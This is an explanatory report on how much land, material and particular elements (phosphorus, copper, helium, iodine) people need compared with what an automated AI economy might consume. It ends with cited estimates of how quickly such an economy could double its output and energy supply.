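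Wilderness counts towards the human share if people would choose to keep it, even if they take nothing from it. An AI economy that covered it with machines would deprive them of something they want. By that definition, 10 billion people could eat factory food, live on the rich-world energy budget and still want well over half of the Earth's land.

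## How much material people need

The world extracts more than three times as much material as it did in 1970, and people in rich countries use several times as much as a decent life seems to require. The ground still holds far more rock than anyone could use. People also rarely care where their materials come from in the way they care about land, because a tonne of steel is equally useful whichever mine the ore came from.

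### Measuring a material footprint

A material footprint is all the raw material that people extract anywhere in the world to supply what a person or country consumes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the main database of these footprints. The International Resource Panel's *Understanding Natural Resource Use with the IRP Global Material Flows Database* gives the formula as

material footprint = domestic extraction + raw material behind imports − raw material behind exports

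Raw material here means biomass such as crops and wood, fossil fuels, metal ores, and non-metallic minerals such as sand, gravel and limestone. Domestic material consumption, a simpler measure than the footprint, counts traded goods at their own weight. If a country imports a one-tonne machine that took ten tonnes of ore, coal and other raw material to make, its domestic material consumption rises by one tonne and its footprint by ten.

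The world extracted 31.1 billion tonnes of material in 1970 and an estimated 107 billion in 2024, according to UNEP figures reported by Statista. That is about 13 tonnes per person a year, up from 8 in 1970. Sand, gravel and similar minerals make up roughly half of the total, biomass a quarter, fossil fuels a sixth and metal ores a tenth. Food accounted for 23.6 billion tonnes in 2020, according to the International Resource Panel, or about 3 tonnes per person.

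A member of the panel writes for the Club of Rome that material footprints exceed 20 tonnes per person in high-income countries and are around 3 to 4 tonnes in low-income ones. Individual countries differ even more, from 1.7 tonnes to 71 in the UNEP data that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues use. Burundi, Liberia and Afghanistan are near the bottom, and Qatar is at the top.

All these figures measure total weight, so a tonne of gravel counts as much as a tonne of copper ore. They are a poor guide to scarcity or environmental damage.

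### Material for a decent life

Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk (2023), in *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*, estimated how much of this people need. They started with Rao and Min's list and took most of the amounts from Millward-Hopkins's 500-watt life. They added a share of shops, offices, sports halls and other shared buildings. Then they used ecoinvent, a database of what industrial processes consume, to trace each item back to the ground. The result is about 6 tonnes per person a year, divided as follows:

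| Need | Raw material per year (kg) | Goods and buildings in use (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,360 | 30 |
| Travel | 1,560 | 640 |
| Housing | 530 | 20,900 |
| Shops, offices and other shared buildings | 450 | 5,500 |
| Communication | 290 | 1 |
| Education | 290 | 2,700 |
| Health care | 260 | 1,800 |
| Clothing | 160 | 40 |
| Hygiene | 110 | – |
| Total | 6,000 | 32,000 |

Food takes the most material because its total includes both the crops and the minerals that go into fertilisers and pesticides. Milk takes more than any other food, at over half a tonne a year. Cars account for nearly three-quarters of the material for travel, though the standard allows only about 2,800 kilometres of driving.

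The 6 tonnes include crop residues and the rock that miners move to reach ore. UNEP's footprints exclude both. By UNEP's definition, people need 4.6 tonnes each, compared with a world average of 12 tonnes in 2019, according to Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. If countries remained as unequal as they are now, average use would have to be 8.4 tonnes for the poorest tenth of each population to have enough. The world average already exceeds that, but 46% of countries fall short of what their own people would need.

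Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk also tested thousands of combinations of diets, buildings and vehicles, and the totals ranged from 3 to 14 tonnes. People need the least material if they live in wooden blocks of flats, eat a vegan diet based on potatoes and drive less. They need the most if they live in residential towers, eat meat and rice, and drive electric cars. Electric cars raise the material needed for travel by about a quarter because they contain more metal. Renewable electricity usually lowers the total because coal power stations need new fuel every day.

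These estimates are probably somewhat low, because they include hospital buildings and laptops but leave out hospital beds and the data centres that laptops connect to.

*Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards around the world*, a later study by Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, applies the method to 176 countries. Using a definition like UNEP's, a decent life takes 3 tonnes of material a year in Ethiopia and 16 in South Africa, where electricity comes mostly from coal. With clean electricity, half as much meat and more cycling, it would take between 2 and 5 tonnes in every country.

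Scaled up to 10 billion people, their results imply about 48 billion tonnes of material a year with 2015 technology and 33 billion with those changes. Both are less than half of what the world extracts now. If everyone used roughly 30 tonnes a year, as Americans do, the total would be 300 billion tonnes, nearly three times present extraction.

### Stocks and flows

The middle column of the table shows the flow, or the amount people use in a year, and the last column shows the stock, or the amount they have at any one time. Food needs a large flow and almost no stock, because people eat it. Housing needs a large stock, but buildings last, so the flow is modest.

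For a stock that has stopped growing, the flow of newly mined material is

new material per year = (stock / lifetime) × (1 − share recycled)

Suppose everyone has 10 tonnes of steel in buildings, vehicles and machines, and it stays in use for 50 years on average. Each person then scraps 200 kilograms a year. If 90% of that is recycled, each person needs 20 kilograms of newly mined metal a year to replace the rest. Ten billion people would have 100 billion tonnes of steel in use and need 200 million tonnes of newly mined metal a year, about a tenth of the steel the world now makes.

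If the same stock grew by 3% a year, each person would need another 300 kilograms a year, 15 times what upkeep takes. Scrap can't supply that, because today's scrap comes from the smaller stock of decades ago.

This is one reason the world recycles so little of what it uses. Recycled material made up 6.9% of the total in 2021, or 7.3 billion tonnes, according to Resource Media's *Global economy needs ‘fundamental restructuring’ to achieve circularity*. Another reason is that nobody can recycle burnt coal or eaten bread. A world that had finished building and ran on sunlight could recycle a much larger share without better technology.

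Much of the world has not finished building the material stock that a decent life requires. *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, by Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues, estimates this stock at about 38 tonnes per person, including the roads and factories that serve people. The average is 181 tonnes in the global north and 19 in sub-Saharan Africa. Only 27% of the world's stock in 2015 supported decent living.

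Closing the gap would take 82 billion tonnes of extra buildings, roads and machines, which is 12% of the 2015 stock. At recent building rates, people could finish this by about 2030 if they built nothing else. But if poorer countries built as rich ones have, adding several tonnes for other purposes for every tonne that meets basic needs, the world's stock would double. Speed need not be an obstacle, since stocks in the region that includes China grew by up to 12.9 tonnes per person a year. At that rate, a region could build what its people need for a decent life in three years.

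Machines that serve people would add to these stocks. Ten 70-kilogram robot carers per person would weigh only 0.7 tonnes, but 1,000 would weigh 70 tonnes. If robots lasted ten years, replacing those 1,000 would take 7 tonnes of new robots per person every year before recycling. Software helpers would need much less material, since they can share chips. Supplying the lavish energy budget from ordinary solar panels on the ground would also take a lot of material. A megawatt of average output takes about 25,000 square metres of panels, weighing some 300 tonnes, which is more than the average person in the global north has in buildings and everything else.

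### Whether rich countries use less

Some researchers think demand for material falls once countries are rich enough. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and the economy at MIT, argues in *More from Less* (2019) that Americans have passed this point. By 2015, American steel use was more than 15% below its 2000 peak, aluminium use was 32% below its peak, and copper use was 40% below its peak. Jesse Ausubel, an environmental scientist, looked at 100 commodities in *The Return of Nature* (2015) and found that American use of 36 had peaked outright, while use of another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy.

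They credit better design and companies competing to cut costs. Drinks cans have become thinner, and a phone can replace a camera, a radio and a shelf of maps.

Steel stocks provide similar evidence. Müller, Wang and Duval found in *Patterns of Iron Use in Societal Evolution* (2011) that the iron in use had levelled off at 8 to 12 tonnes per person in the United States, France and the United Kingdom. This is plausible because a country needs only so many bridges and a family only so many cars. Once the stock is complete, people need steel only to replace what wears out, so annual steel use can fall without anybody having less.

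Other researchers reply that these national figures miss much of what people in rich countries consume. Statistics on American steel use, for example, include imported steel but generally leave out the steel in imported cars. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) compared 186 countries using footprints that count such imports, and found that a 10% higher national income goes with a footprint about 6% larger. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found that four in five of the countries that already use more than they need for decent living have increased their footprints since 1990.

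Part of the disagreement is about what counts as decoupling. Decoupling is relative if material use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if material use falls while the economy grows. Between 1970 and 2024, the world economy grew roughly fivefold and extraction grew about 3.4-fold, so each dollar of output took about a third less material. This decoupling was relative, because annual extraction still rose by 76 billion tonnes. DevelopmentAid reports a UNEP projection that extraction will rise by another 60% by 2060.

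The footprint per person in high-income countries as a group has stayed roughly level since 2000, which suggests a plateau. According to the International Resource Panel, France's total footprint has moved between about 900 million and 1,200 million tonnes since 1970, even though its population grew by about a third and its economy roughly tripled. Brazil's total rose from about 500 million to 3,500 million tonnes, or from 5 to 16 tonnes per person, which is close to France's footprint per person.

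McAfee and Ausubel seem right that getting richer doesn't inevitably mean using more material, but falling American metal use doesn't show that rich people's total demand for materials is falling. The 6% rule probably holds in large part because poorer countries are still building their first roads and sewers, and it may not hold for countries that already have them. Even at the plateau, material use is more than 20 tonnes per person, several times what a decent life requires.

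We also can't infer from a plateau at present incomes how much material people would use if they were a thousand times richer, for the same reasons as with energy. If the 6% rule held up to that income, an American's material footprint would rise from 30 tonnes to about 2,000 tonnes a year.

### How much there is

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham et al., 2020) estimates that everything people had made and were still using weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Streeck's estimate for 2015 is lower, at 710 billion tonnes, mainly because it leaves out the gravel beneath roads and other civil engineering works. The table compares these stocks with the rock within a kilometre of the land surface and with some of the matter in space.

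| | Tonnes | Multiple of the global-north stock for 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Decent-living stock for 10 billion people | 3.8 × 10^11 | 0.2 |
| Everything people had made and were using in 2020 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 0.6 |
| Global-north stock for 10 billion people | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Top kilometre of the world's land | 4 × 10^17 | 220,000 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 million |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^20 | 180 million |

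Giving everyone the same stock of material as people in the global north would take the rock from a pit one kilometre deep and nearly as large as Singapore. If people wanted a hundred times as much, the pit would be about the size of the Republic of Ireland. Even if each person used 2,000 tonnes a year and nothing was recycled, it would take 20,000 years to use up the top kilometre of land.

Total mass therefore almost never limits supply. Rock becomes useful only after somebody has separated the wanted elements from the rest and moved them to where people need them, and both steps take energy.

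Giving 10 billion people 10 tonnes of iron each would take 100 billion tonnes. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so the top kilometre of land contains some 200,000 times that much. Nearly all of it is bound to oxygen and other elements. Breaking those bonds in iron ore takes at least 7.4 gigajoules per tonne of iron, and steelworks use about 20. Melting scrap takes only about 1.3 gigajoules per tonne in principle, because the metal has already been separated. At 20 gigajoules a tonne, making 100 billion tonnes of steel from ore would take more than three years of the world's present energy supply. Shulman's 10,000-terawatt economy could provide that much energy in just over two days.

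Purifying a material can take more energy than extracting it. Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, but freeing a tonne of it from quartz takes at least 32 gigajoules. Making it pure enough for solar cells brings the total to roughly 200 gigajoules with common methods. Impurities also limit recycling. When a shredded car is melted with its wiring, copper gets into the steel and can make it crack during rolling. Recyclers can dilute the copper with fresh iron or sort the scrap better, a job robots might do well.

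Location matters most for materials that are cheap and heavy. A city can run short of building sand while deserts are full of it, because wind-worn grains make poor concrete and sand is expensive to haul. Distance is a much greater obstacle in space. Lifting a tonne of material out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 gigajoules, more than eight times the minimum for freeing a tonne of iron from its ore. Escaping Mercury's gravity takes only 9 gigajoules per tonne, but the material would still have to travel to wherever people wanted it. The matter in asteroids and Mercury would therefore be most useful for building things in space.

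## Which elements could run short

Iron is unlikely to run out, but copper makes up only about 0.003% of the Earth's crust, and some useful elements are even rarer. An economy with more rock than it could use might therefore still run short of a particular metal, and people would then have to compete with machines for it.

### Why predictions of exhaustion have failed

Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine at a profit today. Resources include reserves, plus deposits that might become profitable to mine and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. These definitions roughly follow those of the US Geological Survey (USGS), which publishes the most widely used figures. Crustal abundance is an element's average concentration in the Earth's crust, most of which is ordinary rock rather than ore.

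The three measures give very different amounts for copper. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), a USGS summary, puts reserves at 980 million tonnes, known resources at 1.5 billion and undiscovered resources at perhaps another 3.5 billion. The International Copper Association's *The Long-Term Availability of Copper* (2018) gives a crustal abundance of 28 parts per million. At that concentration, the top kilometre of the world's land contains about 11 trillion tonnes, or 11,000 times the reserves.

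Copper reserves have grown since 1970 despite continued mining. They were only about 280 million tonnes that year. Miners have since extracted 712 million tonnes, yet reserves are now more than three times as large as they were then. Current reserves would last 43 years at the 2025 mining rate of 23 million tonnes a year, but copper will not necessarily run out then, because reserves can keep growing. *Long Term Availability of Copper*, from the International Copper Study Group, reports that the world has had an average of 38 years of reserves since 1960.

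Reserves keep growing because they include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Exploration costs money, and a company that already has decades of ore has little reason to look for more. When prices rise or machinery improves, deposits that were not worth mining become reserves. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore doesn't reliably show when an element will run out.

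The Institute of Ecology also made this mistake about phosphorus in the 1970s, when it predicted that "known potential supplies" would run out before the end of the 21st century. Resources for the Future's *A Worst Case Approach to Mineral Availability* attributes such predictions to confusion over the meanings of words and forecasters' assumptions.

This record is encouraging, but it comes from an economy that grew by a few percent a year. If copper mining doubled every year, today's reserves would last about five and a half years, and all 5 billion tonnes of resources about eight. IIED, a research institute on environment and development, argues that depletion would raise costs slowly over decades, giving people plenty of warning. In an economy that doubled every year, people might get only a few years' warning.

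### Replacing scarce materials with common ones

Goeller and Weinberg (1978) give a more general reason for optimism in *The Age of Substitutability*, first published in 1976. They argue that with cheap energy, people could make nearly everything from practically inexhaustible materials, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement and wood, with little loss in their standard of living. The exceptions are phosphorus, some trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels. A society with abundant energy could also make fuel and plastic from water and carbon dioxide, so the remaining exceptions are mainly the elements that living things need.

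The subtitle of an earlier lecture, *Age of substitutability* (1975), is a question about what we do when the mercury runs out. Mercury has not run out, but people have since stopped using it in most thermometers, batteries and chlorine factories because it is poisonous. The replacements work well enough that few people miss it.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2, a 1% rise in the price of a resource relative to machinery leads firms to use 2% less of the resource for each unit of machinery. In a paper in Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), Joseph Stiglitz shows that enough machinery can make up for an ever-shrinking supply of a resource if the elasticity stays above 1. At exactly 1, this works only if machinery earns a larger share of national income than the resource does. The outcome depends on the elasticity when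 the resource has almost run out, which nobody can measure while it is still plentiful.

The physicist Robert Ayres, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, objects that economists have tended to assume, mostly for convenience, that technology can overcome every barrier. Phosphorus supports his objection, since no machinery can make wheat grow without it. Goeller looks several hundred years ahead and sets aside economic, legal and political obstacles, but the USGS geologist Donald Brobst, in Smith's collection, thinks any estimate of usable resources has to include them. An AI economy would remove much of the labour cost of mining, but mining companies would still need permission to dig up a valley where people live.

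### Phosphorus

Every living cell contains phosphorus, and farmers have no substitute for it. Jasinski's *Phosphate Rock* (2026), another USGS summary, reports no imminent shortage. The world mined 250 million tonnes of phosphate rock in 2025 and has reserves of 73 billion tonnes, enough for about 290 years at that rate. Resources exceed 300 billion tonnes. Stiglitz argues that when reserves would last several hundred years, scarcity is at most a very long-run problem.

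Morocco has 50 of the world's 73 billion tonnes of phosphate rock reserves, which makes the supply less secure. A war or an export ban there could raise food prices long before the rock ran out.

People could also manage with much less phosphorus. Fertiliser used about 21 million tonnes of it in 2025, or 2.5 kilograms per person, while an adult needs only about a quarter of a kilogram a year in food. Much of the rest stays in the soil, washes into rivers or ends up in manure. Adults excrete nearly all the phosphorus they eat, so sewage works could return it to farms. Bacteria grown in food factories need phosphorus too, but it is easier to recover from a tank than from a field.

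If the good deposits ran out, ordinary rock contains about 0.1% phosphorus. Suppose digging up and grinding a tonne of rock takes 0.1 gigajoules, roughly what copper mines use now. Then

energy per tonne of element = energy per tonne of rock / concentration

which is 0.1 / 0.001, or 100 gigajoules for a tonne of phosphorus. Supplying all of today's fertiliser this way would take 0.07 terawatts, or about 0.3% of the energy the world uses. Separating the phosphorus chemically might take several times as much again, but even that would be affordable.

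Seawater is a worse source of phosphorus. It contains about 60 milligrams per cubic metre, so each tonne of phosphorus would require nearly 17 million cubic metres of water. Just lifting that water ten metres would take 1,600 gigajoules.

### Copper

Copper is easier to replace than phosphorus but harder to extract from ordinary rock. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in power cables and electrical equipment, optical fibre in telecommunications, and plastic in water pipes. An aluminium wire has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much. Aluminium also makes up around 8% of the Earth's crust. Recycled scrap, including factory offcuts, provides about 30% of the American copper supply.

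Ordinary rock contains 28 parts per million of copper, so producing a tonne of copper from it would require digging and grinding about 36,000 tonnes of rock, using about 3,600 gigajoules. That is nearly a hundred times the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper today. The energy estimate is probably too low, because much of the copper is scattered through other minerals and grinding alone would not free it.

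Supplying today's demand this way would take at least 2.6 terawatts, or 13% of the energy the world now uses. In Shulman's 10,000-terawatt economy, it would take only 0.03%. Moving the rock would be a bigger problem than supplying the energy. Miners would have to move more than 800 billion tonnes of it a year, nearly eight times all the material the world extracts now. A pit 100 metres deep would have to grow by more than the area of Luxembourg every year.

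### Helium

Most helium comes from natural gas fields, and what people release goes into the air. Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) puts production in 2025 at 190 million cubic metres. Identified resources are about 40 billion cubic metres, enough for roughly 210 years at that rate.

Many uses of helium have alternatives, such as argon for welding and hydrogen for some balloons and airships. Nothing replaces helium for cooling below about −256°C, which the superconducting magnets in most MRI scanners need. But recent sealed scanners hold only a few litres of it, and researchers are developing superconductors that nitrogen could cool. Large users in the United States seldom recycle helium, though systems that capture and reuse it are becoming more common.

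Air contains about 5 parts per million of helium, so extracting a cubic metre of helium would require some 190,000 cubic metres of air. A modern plant uses about 0.08 kilowatt-hours to separate each cubic metre of air, which implies about 55 gigajoules per cubic metre of helium. Meeting present helium demand this way would take about 0.3 terawatts. Factories already extract neon from air, where it is three to four times as common as helium.

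The table compares these last-resort costs with today's prices, assuming electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and ignoring equipment and chemical separation.

| | Phosphorus | Copper | Helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in 2025 | 250 million tonnes of rock | 23 million tonnes | 190 million m³ |
| Reserves | 73 billion tonnes of rock | 980 million tonnes | At least 12 billion m³ |
| Reserves in years of present use | 290 | 43 | At least 65 |
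| Last resort | Ordinary rock | Ordinary rock | Air |
| Power to meet present demand from it | 0.07 terawatts | 2.6 terawatts | 0.3 terawatts |
| Cost of that energy | $1.40 per kg | $50 per kg | $760 per m³ |
| Price in 2025 | About $0.80 per kg | About $11 per kg | About $12 per m³ |

If electricity became ten times cheaper, the energy to extract copper from ordinary rock would cost about half today's copper price. Goeller and Weinberg's argument therefore looks sound as long as energy is cheap, but it would be weaker if demand from machines kept energy expensive.

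### What a solar build-out would take

An AI economy would need large amounts of some of the same elements. In 2026 Damon Binder, who studies how fast such an economy could grow, designed a minimal solar power system and calculated how much of each element it would need at different sizes. The largest version would cover all the world's land. The figures below are in millions of tonnes, except in the last column, which shows how much power the system could supply before its construction used up today's reserves.

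| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | 6,000 terawatts (all land) | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | About 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
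| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

The system would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves hold before it reached 100 terawatts, the total for the rich-world budget. At 1,000 terawatts, it would need twice the tin in current reserves and 90% of the copper. Covering all land would take more than three times the copper in known resources, and slightly more than the USGS expects to exist, including undiscovered deposits.

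Nobody has built this system, which Binder designed with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. The panels are thin plastic films that roll out over the ground and last about a year. They contain two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well enough to work at half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Manufacturers don't yet make such double-layer cells at scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours. The table is therefore better evidence of which elements might run short than of when they would.

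The design could also use substitutes for some elements. Only the perovskite needs caesium, and Binder expects that caesium-free versions are possible. The long-distance cables are already aluminium, which could replace much of the copper in the shorter cables and converters. Ordinary silicon panels use neither caesium nor iodine, but they take about a year to generate as much energy as it takes to make them.

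Iodine could come from the sea, where it is about as concentrated as phosphorus. Extracting enough for 100 terawatts would require processing some 150,000 cubic kilometres of seawater, about four times what the world's rivers carry in a year. Lifting that water ten metres would use less than two days of the system's output. Providing the pumps and filters would probably be harder than providing the energy.

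The table counts only the first set of panels, which would need replacing as they wore out, so recycling would matter a great deal. Even if recyclers recovered 90% of the iodine from each year's worn-out panels, keeping 100 terawatts running would take 0.9 million tonnes of new iodine a year, which would add up to today's reserves every seven years.

### Shortage or higher prices

People need far less of most of these elements than the machines would. An adult needs about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, so 10 billion people need around 550 tonnes a year. The iodine in a 100-terawatt solar power system would meet that need for more than 16,000 years. People hardly need caesium, beyond small amounts for uses such as atomic clocks. They use more tin, in solder and food cans, but aluminium or glass containers can replace the cans.

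People need phosphorus, but Binder's design hardly uses it. Other designs might use more, for example in lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are common in electric cars and contain nearly 0.4 kilograms of phosphorus per kilowatt-hour of storage. Twelve hours of storage for 1,000 terawatts would require more than 4 billion tonnes of phosphorus, nearly half the amount in today's phosphate reserves. However, lithium would run short long before phosphorus did, and Binder's iron-air batteries need neither element.

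Humanity and an AI economy would compete most directly for copper. People in rich countries have roughly 200 kilograms each in wiring, pipes and motors. Providing the same for 10 billion people would take 2 billion tonnes, twice today's reserves, though some of that copper is already in use. A 1,000-terawatt solar system would need another 884 million tonnes, bringing the total to well over half of all expected resources. If copper lasted 40 years and recyclers recovered 80% of it, maintaining the 2 billion tonnes used by people would take 10 million tonnes of new metal a year, less than half of what miners produce now.

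Higher prices therefore seem more likely than lasting shortages. Demand from machines could raise the price of good copper ore, but people could switch to aluminium, and cheap energy would limit copper's long-run price. Sudden growth could still cause temporary shortages, because opening a mine takes time even with robots.

Phosphate is cheap enough that most people could absorb a large price rise. At the American price of about $100 a tonne, all the phosphate rock mined in 2025 was worth $25 billion, or $3 per person. A tenfold rise would be a nuisance to a rich household, but a poor farmer might go without fertiliser, however much phosphate was still in the ground.

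## How fast an automated economy could outgrow human use

Data centres still use a small share of the world's energy. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the 20 terawatts of primary energy the world uses. The IEA puts their share of world electricity at 1.5%. The share is 1.7% if total demand is 28,200 terawatt-hours, the figure in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

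Only part of this is AI, since data centres also store files, stream films and process payments. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and Enlit World reports that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Unless the other data centres used less than the year before, AI-focused ones used at most 44% of the 2025 total, or 24 gigawatts. Nearly all of that still serves people, who use AI to write, search and program.

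The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Its newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the figure at 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Either way, their electricity use would double in about five years. Purpose-built AI data centres are growing much faster from a small base. The IEA tracks 93 of them and infers that their potential capacity reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, which means it doubled about every seven months.

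Demand from everything else grows more slowly. Down To Earth reports that world electricity use should grow by 3.6% a year until 2030, at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy use. Total energy use would therefore grow by at most 1.4% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 50 years. Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected increase in electricity use. Other causes include industry, appliances, air conditioning, heat pumps and electric vehicles (Crellin, 2026, *Global power demand to accelerate in 2026 and 2027, IEA says*).

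### Machines that build machines

An AI economy could grow much faster than today's because it could make its own workers. A country that doubles its stock of machine tools today still needs people to run them, and people take about twenty years to grow up. If robots did all the work, including mining, smelting and building more robots, a larger stock of machines could add new ones faster. The factories would together have to make everything they needed, but no single robot would have to copy itself.

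If the stock of machines grows at a steady rate g per year, then

machines after t years = machines now × e^(g × t)

doubling time = 0.693 / g

A continuous growth rate, g, of 1 a year means the automated economy doubles in a little over eight months. The part of the system that takes longest to reproduce limits g. If robots could copy themselves in a month but power stations needed two years to generate the energy for their own replacements, the extra robots would soon stand idle for lack of electricity.

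### A first doubling in about a year

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast an automated economy could first double. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines might build things atom by atom. Their estimates are for the start of the robot stage and assume today's physical technology and as much AI labour as anyone could use.

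One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth. If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI management might make the same equipment two to four times as productive. The estimate leaves out human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this.

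Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If robots and factories both had to double within a year, each robot would have to cover about ten times as much of that cost. They therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

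These estimates give little more than an order of magnitude. Both use today's prices, which would change greatly if machines did all the work. Davidson and Hadshar say they have limited confidence in their methods, and they suggest about one year in the main text but settle on "a few years" in the appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but the rest of the economy supplied their factories with workers and materials.

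Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. It uses animals to set an upper limit on speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so machines might eventually double as quickly.

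### What industries need from each other

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from records of what American industries buy and own. Input-output tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries and show what each buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder removes the workers, adds the robots and computing that would replace them, and calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

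With only one industry, the calculation would be

g = (output − materials used − equipment worn out) / equipment owned

where the top line is per year. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials and requires 60 cents' worth of equipment, of which 5 cents' worth wears out. That leaves 45 cents for new equipment, so g is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75 a year, and output doubles in 11 months. With 400 industries, the calculation also has to find the best mix, because extra steelworks are no use without enough machine shops to shape the steel.

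Binder calculates that an automated economy using current technology could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year, which means a doubling every seven months. If solar panels supplied the electricity and electricity replaced fossil fuels, the maximum would be 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. Both figures assume that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency and that nobody builds offices or anything else for human staff. With less favourable assumptions, including construction delays, Binder still finds a doubling time well under two years.

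Robots hardly affect the result because he expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate would not change significantly.

Different production methods could cut the doubling time to four to eight months, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. If robot labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill, with many workers and less machinery, might be a better model than a modern one. Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder is fairly confident about the savings from removing offices and other provisions for human staff, but less confident about the other changes.

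All these rates describe an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and power. The present economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and would need time to change. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also models that transition, and estimates that the first doubling of energy output would take about four to five years under the most plausible assumptions. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years.

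The tables are measurements, but the growth rates come from a model, and Binder has to assume that AI could do every necessary job. In 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the method can forecast a familiar economy a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast an economy hundreds of times larger with no workers.

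### Energy payback time

Solar power roughly halves Binder's growth rate because panels take a long time to generate the energy needed to make more panels. Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Even if everything else were free,

maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

In Binder's tables, the payback time is about a month for current power stations and 1.6 years for solar power, which limits solar-powered growth to 0.64 a year. The whole solar economy grows at only 0.48 a year because it also has to build everything that uses the power. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would cause enormous carbon emissions.

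The payback time could be much shorter if panels did not have to last. Most of the material in a silicon panel helps it survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, panels installed ten years earlier would supply a negligible part of the power, so making panels last that long would waste energy that could have gone into building more of them.

Each square metre of Binder's one-year plastic panels would weigh about 100 grams, take 4.1 megajoules to make, and produce an average of 40 watts in a sunny place. It would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises that time to 10.4 days for the whole system. If that were the only limit, energy supply could double in a week.

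But the factories that make the system also take energy to build. The energy used to build an aluminium smelter is spread over decades of production today, but would be spread over only weeks in an economy that doubled every few weeks. Counting the energy to build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 13 days, and counting their construction time as well lengthens it to 16. The doubling times for Binder's four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, stay between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport.

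These figures are limits only on how fast energy supply can grow. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that producing them could limit growth more than energy does. He also relied on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how light the factories could be. The calculation makes it plausible that energy would not limit an AI economy to doubling once a year, but a whole economy would need much more than fast-growing solar farms to double every fortnight.

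The doubling times rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots, most recently | 6 years | Measured |
| Capacity of purpose-built AI data centres, 2024–2026 | 7 months | Inferred by the IEA |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025–2030 | 5 years | IEA projection |
| Robots, soon after full automation | About 1 year | Rough estimate from prices |
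| Energy output, starting from the present economy | 4–5 years, then about half that | Modelled |
| Automated economy with current technology | 7 months | Modelled |
| Automated economy with solar electricity | 17 months | Modelled |
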